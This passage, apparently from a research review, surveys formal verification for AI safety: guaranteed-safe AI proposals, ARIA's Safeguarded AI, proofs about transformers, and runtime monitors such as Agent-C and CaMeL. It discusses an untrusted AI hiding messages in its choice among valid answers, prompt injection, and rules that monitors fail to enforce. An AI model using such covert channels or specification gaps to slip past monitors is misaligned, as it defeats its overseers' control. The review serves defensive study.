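Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a computer has finitely many states, so a safety property either has a proof or can be violated, and a powerful adversary may find the violation. This is correct for properties of the computer itself. But whether a drone harms anyone also depends on its surroundings, and the argument applies only to a formal model of those. Even a simple specification can fail to capture its full purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a system that met this specification would still admit an intruder with a stolen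 password.

An untrusted AI might also hide a message or a harmful effect in its choice among several answers that all pass the check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 framework, proposes that the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few practical tasks have a single correct answer. If 1,024 schedules for a power grid all passed, the AI's choice could convey ten bits. The post therefore suggests limiting the amount of choice where requiring a single correct answer is too strict.

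### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple launched the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this demonstration would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

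The programme's aims have since changed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the agency had cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in her revised programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more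 resilient.

ARIA made these changes because circumstances outside the programme had changed, not because guarantees for physical systems had failed a trial. The changes are therefore weak evidence about whether such guarantees are feasible.

ARIA's reported results for physical systems are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products, but ARIA does not report a deployed system with a guarantee.

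The cybersecurity work should provide a more direct test. On a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build production-grade security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. A separate team will attack each verified system, which could expose false assumptions in the proofs. ARIA has not yet announced who won funding in the first round, which closed in July 2026.

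### Proofs about a model and not the world

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the tool could not show that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

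Supporters reply that an inexact model can still support a valid guarantee if it is conservative, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation. To prove that a machine never overheats, for example, engineers don't need to predict its exact temperature, only to show that it stays below a limit.

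The aviation proofs show that conservative models work but can delay the guarantee. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for anything the pilot might do before responding, their guarantee took effect much later. Engineers also need evidence that a conservative model is conservative enough. The post's own example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, lacks such evidence. Its developers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but the post acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

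Probabilistic guarantees can include the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and must be safe for a day with 99% probability. Then ε can be at most about one in 86 million. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to observe about 260 million decisions without a modelling error to establish this with 95% confidence. That would take about 300 days of operation in unchanging conditions.

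Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates but objects to calling those estimates guarantees. A sound limit falls between an estimate and a guarantee because it is a theorem about a probability. It may be too loose to reassure anyone, like the limit of about one in 17 for VerticalCAS.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers using the framework would still have to convince others that the world model is accurate, and that they might do better to list the possible threats and examine them directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The ACAS Xu work supports them, because searching Bak and Tran's idealised model exposed the tail chase, a fault that a list of threats could easily have missed. That is a good reason to build formal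 models, even where they cannot support a guarantee.

A correct proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether it matches the design in the proof, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell at all. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann still listed the problem as open in 2026.

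### Models of people and living things

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, a computer would have to simulate about 36 trillion human cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that an easier proof is enough: showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The test is conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it covers only infection, and Dickson also mentions harmful DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving synthesised DNA is safe for humans is far beyond present science, partly because biologists don't yet know what much of our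 own genetic material does.

People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. But if the set includes anything a chatbot's user might do with an answer, almost no useful answer can be proved harmless. If the set leaves some behaviours out, someone has to justify leaving them out. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The post concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions. It recommends domains that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

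Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. However, an attacker's model only has to be good enough to find one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to account for everything that an approved plan might lead to. People must also be able to audit the model behind a guarantee, which may be impossible with an AI's internal model.

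### Defining harm

A near mid-air collision is defined by exact distances, but harm has no exact definition, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail when a powerful system optimises its score on that measure, because the system can score well and still cause harm. This is known as Goodhart's law.

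The problem arises even when only software is involved. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program could still send a series of normal-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every way the program could damage other systems, including ways nobody has discovered. This matters for AI agents, which often work with other people's systems.

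Supporters respond by proposing narrower specifications. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests defining states that the system must avoid, without formalising everything that people value. In a black-box Simplex architecture, for instance, the specification can require only that the backup can always recover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrow rules, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They add that outsiders can inspect and dispute an explicit specification. Narrower specifications make the problem manageable, but they guarantee less. For example, a synthesiser that cannot make the pathogens on a list gives no protection against one missing from that list.

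Omohundro's aims also sound more modest in his replies to critics than in the 2023 paper. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he wrote that he is focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, and that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. One commenter replied that this would be a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

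### What cheap proof changes

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the hard steps were generating code to meet a specification and proving that the code met it. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Dickson countered that many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification, and that there was much less evidence that AI would help with those. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" to safety applications.

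The forecast about theorem proving has come true. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later there was also a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger batch of results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in that batch, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. They estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

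When a computer checks the proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the large release, nobody had compared its formal statements with the original problems. Checking the statements takes far less work than checking the proofs. For a release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages.

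A checked theorem can also cover less than the claims published with it. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces shaped like a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

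Mathematics is the easiest case because a famous problem has an agreed statement and needs no environment model. Safety engineers have no agreed statement to prove and must model the environment. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The history of the ACAS Xu networks fits this view. Solvers became much faster, but the 2025 competition still used the same ten properties, including the one whose failures Katz and colleagues had reported as acceptable. This evidence is limited, since competitions keep their problems fixed to compare tools.

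Easily produced proofs can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to suggest new ones, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. Counterexamples already led Julian and colleagues to replace their first property for VerticalCAS. But someone still has to decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the system or in the specification.

Letting AI judge a specification by whether it can be proved would also be risky. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop for translating mathematics into formal language, which accepts a translation if the AI can prove it and use it to prove other statements. This test is reasonable for theorems already known to be true, but in safety work a specification that requires too little is often the easiest to prove.

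Easier proof helps least with the environment model, which engineers have to build from measurements. Ivanov and colleagues could not have learned from a theorem prover that surfaces in their hallway would deflect laser beams. Software usually needs a simpler environment model, so easier proof should help most with software, which fits ARIA's move towards cybersecurity. Ammann reports that verified components from HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

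Those proofs took a great deal of human labour, and there is still little evidence that AI can do this work for large programs. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. This is evidence that AI can write code quickly, but not that it can prove the code correct. In its first cybersecurity call, ARIA described the idea that AI can make such proofs practical at scale as a hypothesis to test.

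Proofs about neural networks are also still hard to produce. In 2026 no competition tool could solve the full spacecraft-docking problem, although its controller is tiny. AI theorem provers may help indirectly, by finding general arguments like the one that Teuber and colleagues took from Jeannin and colleagues. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. But verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and solvers have still settled all the original ACAS Xu properties. Size may be the more immediate obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle.

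## What can be proved about a language model itself

A language model's inputs, as well as its size, make it hard to verify. An ACAS Xu property sets a range for each of five inputs, such as distance or speed, and these ranges form a five-dimensional box. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no one can describe the harmful requests among them as a box. Two requests for the same dangerous instructions may have no words in common, and changing one word can make a harmless request harmful.

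### Why attention loosens the bounds

Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes a score s for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ)

An attention layer multiplies each token's values by its weight and adds up the results. A unit in an ACAS Xu network multiplies its inputs only by fixed numbers, but attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the prompt. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which bounds each such product above and below by linear functions. These bounds can be loose. For example, if x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the bounds on xy at x = y = 0 are −1 and 1, although the product there is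 0.

Softmax adds to the problem. Suppose an attention layer combines two tokens that both have the value 1, and each score can range from −1 to 1. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always 1. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so a verifier that treats the weights separately must allow outputs from 0.24 to 1.76.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes this error by computing the exact extremes for given score ranges, but it still treats the scores as independent of each other. On synthetic attention problems, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. At 32 tokens, the correct answer stayed ahead on average even under the strongest attack, so loose bounds probably explain many of the failures.

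### Small changes to words

Shi and colleagues verified that a classifier's label stays the same when the numbers representing certain words change slightly. A verifier can handle this range of numbers, but most points in it don't correspond to any word. Replacing words with synonyms is a more meaningful change, but someone has to decide what counts as a synonym. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) allows up to eight similar words for each word and drops those for which a language model assigns the sentence a much lower probability. With up to nine options per word, including the original, a 20-word review can have up to 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹.

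*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified classifiers based on BERT, a language model whose smaller version has about 110 million parameters. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. If one label wins by a large enough margin, no permitted set of word substitutions can change the outcome. The method needs only the model's outputs, so attention causes no difficulty. However, the certificate covers the combined result, not a single run of the model. Like the robustness proofs for ACAS Xu, it doesn't show that the label is correct.

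### Proofs from a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to shorten proofs of model performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has about 8,300 parameters, fewer than one ACAS Xu network.

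There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them. Doing so proved an average accuracy of 99.92%. The group then examined how the models work. A model puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number one below it, then copies the numbers it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses this structure needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It took about one four-millionth of the computation and still guaranteed 95.31% accuracy. A proof that took a sixteenth of that computation guaranteed only 70.2%.

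These guarantees cover every prompt that the models can receive, but the approach is hard to extend to larger models. Whatever the researchers can't explain, they must treat as an error that takes its worst possible value, and such errors build up from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) limits the error e after layer l by

eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + dₗ

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and d is the new error it adds. If every layer could double the error and add 0.01, the limit after ten layers would be about 10, roughly a thousand times the error from one layer.

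That paper also outlines how to derive proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers but none for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies more limited facts, such as which tokens receive the most attention throughout a small neighbourhood of one input.

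### BEAVER and the responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) obtains guarantees for much larger models by considering one prompt at a time. The user fixes the model, its sampling settings, the prompt, a maximum response length and a constraint that a program can check. BEAVER then calculates bounds on P, the probability that the model's response satisfies the constraint. Running the model gives the exact probability of each next token, so BEAVER doesn't need to bound anything inside the network.

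The search builds a tree of possible responses:

1. It starts with the empty response, which has a probability of 1. The limits on P are 0 and 1.
2. It takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model on it once, in what is called a forward pass. This gives the probability of every next token, and multiplying gives the probability of each longer response.
3. It checks finished responses against the constraint. If a response satisfies the constraint, its probability goes into the lower limit. If not, the search subtracts it from the upper limit.
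4. It repeats these steps until no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance, ε.

Some constraints allow the search to reject unfinished responses too. Suppose a model writes shell commands, and the constraint forbids "rm", which deletes files. Any response that begins with "rm" then violates the constraint, whatever follows. With ε = 0.1, the search might run as follows:

| Forward pass | Response extended | Resulting responses and their probabilities | Limits on P |
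|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "ls" 0.60, "rm" 0.25 (violation), "echo" 0.15 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | "ls" | finished 0.30 (safe), "ls -a" 0.24, "ls -R" 0.06 | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| 3 | "ls -a" | finished 0.18 (safe), "ls -a &&" 0.06 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| 4 | "echo" | "echo hi" 0.09, "echo hello" 0.06 | 0.48 to 0.75 |

The four unresolved responses now each have a probability below 0.1, so BEAVER has verified the prompt to tolerance 0.1. But the limits on P are still 0.27 apart, because the tolerance applies to each of these probabilities, not to their total.

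The example also shows why the search needs the fewest forward passes. Four unfinished responses have a probability above 0.1 and don't already violate the constraint: the empty one, "ls", "ls -a" and "echo". Any search that builds such a tree must run the model on all four to resolve them. BEAVER runs the model on only these four, because a response is never more probable than its beginning. Suresh and colleagues proved that no search of this type can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest limits on P or the quickest decision about whether a prompt is safe.

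### Results on models with up to 70 billion parameters

In the original experiments, BEAVER's limits were 6 to 8 times tighter than those from a sampling method given the same amount of computation. The sampling method also adds up exact probabilities, but it draws whole responses at random and often draws the same ones again.

For a revision in late 2026, Suresh and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, with added instructions that push the model to misbehave. They classed a prompt as safe if they could prove that P is above 90%, and as risky if they could prove that it is below 90%. A "safe" prompt can therefore still produce a violation almost one time in ten. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters:

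| Violation | Method | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking an email address | BEAVER | 157 | 124 | 19 | 20 |
| | Sampling | 157 | 119 | 24 | 243 |
| Writing insecure code | BEAVER | 97 | 57 | 146 | about 1,070 |
| | Sampling | 95 | 29 | 176 | about 1,770 |
| Writing toxic text | BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 | about 580 |
| | Sampling | 4 | 64 | 232 | about 2,470 |

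Email addresses are easy to check because they are short and only a few are likely. Longer responses spread the probability over many different wordings. Even if each token had a probability of 0.9, a particular response of 66 tokens would have a probability below 0.001, the tolerance used for code and toxic text. The tests limited responses to 32 tokens for those two tasks, but many prompts remained undecided. Reducing the tolerance helps but takes much more computation. For insecure code from a model with 4 billion parameters, a tolerance ten times smaller reduced the undecided prompts from 143 to 99 but took about five times as many forward passes.

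Refusals are hard to certify for the same reason, since a model can word a refusal in so many ways. Suresh and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. One model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 of 500 cases, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of those 301.

The constraints also count text as toxic only if a particular classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5, and code as insecure only if it matches one of 64 patterns. The limits on P therefore don't account for toxic text or security flaws that these checks miss. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but the values in the experiments varied slightly from run to run, a weakness similar to the rounding errors in Reluplex.

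Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also analyze one prompt at a time, but they steer the search towards harmful responses. Their method proves a minimum probability of harm, so it can show that a prompt is risky but never that the prompt is safe. In Suresh and colleagues' own comparison, the method identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER on both tasks tested.

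### One prompt, sampled prompts and all prompts

People could call a model "verified" on the basis of three very different claims. BEAVER's claim is about the responses to one prompt. It is certain if the probabilities are right, but it doesn't cover a prompt that differs by even one word.

A statistical certificate, such as those in *Lumos* (2025), covers a distribution of prompts and relies on a random sample, as a test on simulated encounters does. Suresh and colleagues combined this method with BEAVER. They drew 300 toxicity prompts from a set of 5,000, made by pairing each of 50 sentence openings with 100 sets of instructions. BEAVER classed 93 of the 300 as risky, so they concluded with 95% confidence that it would class between 25.8% and 36.6% of the whole set as risky. The true share could be much higher, because BEAVER left 133 of the 300 prompts undecided.

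Such a certificate depends on the chosen distribution, just as a risk ratio depends on the encounter model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that grade other models' outputs, states this condition. Changing the prompts, the model that produces the text or its sampling settings requires a new calculation. The distribution may include attempts to bypass safeguards, but an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random and can keep using a very rare prompt that defeats the safeguards.

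A proof covering all prompts would rule out such an attack. Reluplex proved such statements for every input in a region, and Gross and colleagues did so for the average accuracy of their toy models. None of the work described here proves such a statement about a full-size language model. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write that verification of language models still relies mainly on probing and testing. They propose translating transformers into weighted automata, a simpler and better understood type of sequence model, as a step towards formal methods.

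### Long interactions and tool results

Agents are harder to verify because the result of each action, such as opening a web page or running a program, becomes part of the next prompt. BEAVER can analyze the next response once that prompt is fixed, but a guarantee for the whole task would also need a model of everything the tools might return. A separate program can check each action before it takes effect, but this restricts the agent without proving anything about the model.

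A model's own reasoning can have a similar effect. Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model for each of ten toxicity prompts, then used BEAVER to analyze the answers that could follow each chain. Seven of the ten prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The limits hold only for the chain analyzed, so statistics are again needed to cover all the reasoning the model might produce.

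Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026). They found no system that formally guarantees the safety of an agent's plan over a whole task.

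## Enforcing formal rules on an agent's actions

A monitor like the one in a Simplex architecture can check an agent's actions before they take effect. Agents act mainly through tool calls, which are requests such as "read order 1234". A tool call has a name and a fixed list of arguments, so it is much easier to check than free text. Developers write the rules as ordinary code or in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

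### One rule, from English to a blocked call

A shop wants its service agent to authenticate customers before reading their accounts. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, take such a rule from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. The shop's policy tells the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, by email address or by name and postcode. Their system, Agent-C, turns the email version into a condition on the history of tool calls. Slightly simplified, it is

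call(t) = read(o) ⇒ there is a t′ < t with call(t′) = find_customer(email) and output(t′) = owner(o)

The agent may read order o at step t only if an earlier lookup of a customer by email returned the owner of that order.

In one test case, a customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent guarded by a second language model, which judged whether each action followed the policy, read the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C handles the request differently:

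1. The agent proposes to read the order, but the call does not run yet.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner in the shop's records and adds the proposed call to the history.
3. A solver searches for any continuation of this history that satisfies the rule. None exists, because the rule needs an earlier lookup and later calls cannot change the past.
4. Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate something else.
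5. The agent asks for the email address and looks up the customer. If the result matches the order's owner, Agent-C lets the agent read the order.

Kamath and colleagues proved that if the history complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The theorem holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. It assumes that the shop's records are accurate and that no other process changes them during the check.

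"Complies" has a weaker meaning for rules about the future. Suppose a rule requires the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a ticket because some later sequence of actions would close it, but the solver does not check that the agent will take those actions. If the agent tries to finish with the ticket still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

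The formula is also weaker than the word "authenticate" implies, because it accepts anyone who knows the customer's email address and does not check where the agent got that address.

### Where different systems place the check

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simpler runtime monitor. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or ask the model to reconsider. The checks are ordinary Python functions that nobody has proved correct, so the monitor is only as reliable as those functions.

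Hand-written rules can still work well. On a benchmark of household-robot tasks, they stopped every hazardous task, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to wet. If someone forgets to list a houseplant, the robot can't water it, but the omission doesn't make the robot less safe.

VeriGuard adds a proof about the checking code itself. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model turn an English security request into a policy function p and a set of formal conditions. Before the agent runs, an automatic verifier tries to prove

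{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model uses the error report to revise the code.

The proof does not cover the steps before and after it. A language model writes the conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say that users must check by hand that the conditions match their intent. During operation, a language model reads the agent's output and fills in the policy's arguments. If it extracts the wrong recipient from an email, the proved code will still run correctly but will apply the policy to the wrong person.

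The benchmark used to test VeriGuard also cannot measure how much security the proof adds, because the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before formal verification was added. A language model that simply judged compliance also stopped every attack, though agents completed more tasks on average with VeriGuard.

Some developers build agents as fixed workflows, which are graphs whose nodes are model calls, tools and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks such graphs before deployment. The tool extracts the graph from the developer's code and represents each rule as a small automaton that tracks, for example, whether a draft is still waiting for review. It then searches every reachable combination of node and automaton state, which covers all paths through the graph, including paths that tests never run. A graph with 12 nodes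 and an automaton with two states have at most 24 combinations.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural faults in five and no human approval step in ten. These results hold only if the extracted graph matches the real program. In one framework, the tool recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name. The check also does not examine what the model writes at each step. It cannot cover agents that choose their steps as they go, which Dantas and colleagues describe as the dominant way of working in realistic deployments.

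CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is designed to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as an address. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call.

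In CaMeL, hidden instructions can corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the plan. Policies limit the damage from corrupted values, for example by refusing to set a new password that did not come from the user. The design assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the labels and policies are correct. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with little effect on task performance. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features inherited from Python, such as exceptions, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

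CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model. Because the model lets each loop repeat any number of times, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. In a scenario based on a computer-security team, it rejected all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had designed the scenario's rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mainly confirms that difference. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

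### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

All these systems enforce the rule as someone wrote it, and translating a rule from English into formal language can change its meaning. *Planetarium* (2024) tested whether language models could translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. GPT-4o produced seemingly valid descriptions in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A verifier given an incorrect translation may produce a valid proof about a different problem from the one intended.

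These figures are a poor guide to current systems because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and had no worked examples. The benchmark also covers only three simple domains, such as stacking blocks, and tests planning problems instead of safety rules.

Newer results are more encouraging but less direct, because they measure what the rules catch and not whether the rules preserve the intended meaning. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87% of risky code but only 71% of hazards in the household tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules from the shop's English policy, a small agent under those rules complied in every task and completed as many tasks as it did with hand-written rules. That is good evidence for one detailed policy, but many real instructions are vaguer. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended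 tasks.

CaMeLoT restricts the language model to choosing from ten fixed forms, such as "b only after a". Ordinary code then rejects unknown tools and writes the formula. This prevents malformed formulas, but the model can still choose the wrong form.

Formulas written by experts can also miss the intended meaning. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or who owns it. In Nikolaou and colleagues' scenario, a rule described as "human approval before strong action" requires only that the plan has requested approval. Their example of a safe plan requests approval and then isolates a computer from the network without checking whether it was granted. Xavier and colleagues' rule for approving software deployments,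 as printed, requires approval to follow the deployment, so a workflow that deploys first can pass. The tools may prevent some of these problems, for example if the approval request waits for an answer, but the formulas do not require them to.

A rule that requires too little is hard to notice because it usually produces no counterexample that would prompt anyone to re-examine it. When the ACAS Xu networks failed property 2, by contrast, the counterexamples led researchers to ask whether the property was right.

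### The verifier tax

Even a correct rule only stops bad actions, and users also want the agent to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the policy. It tests two open models on tau-bench, GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B (about 9 billion). In the guarded version, the same model also plans each step and acts as a verifier, with the policy in its prompt. This verifier is not a formal monitor. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal goes ahead anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of guarded runs.

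| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant calls, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Even a verifier that independently caught each non-compliant call with 94% probability would miss at least one in about 46% of tasks with ten such calls. Most of the violations occurred because the models used details that neither the customer nor a tool had given them. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative.

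However, the figures do not show that blocking caused the low rate of safe success. The rate was already between 0 and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one raised it slightly in three of the four settings. The total share of completed tasks hardly changed. The verifier's clearest drawback was that agents using it needed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant empirical finding on enforcement but note that it rests on a single study. The models in that study were small and far behind the current frontier. A stronger model may be much better at finding a permitted route after an action is blocked, so the result needs replication before anyone treats it as a general limit.

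### What happens after a block

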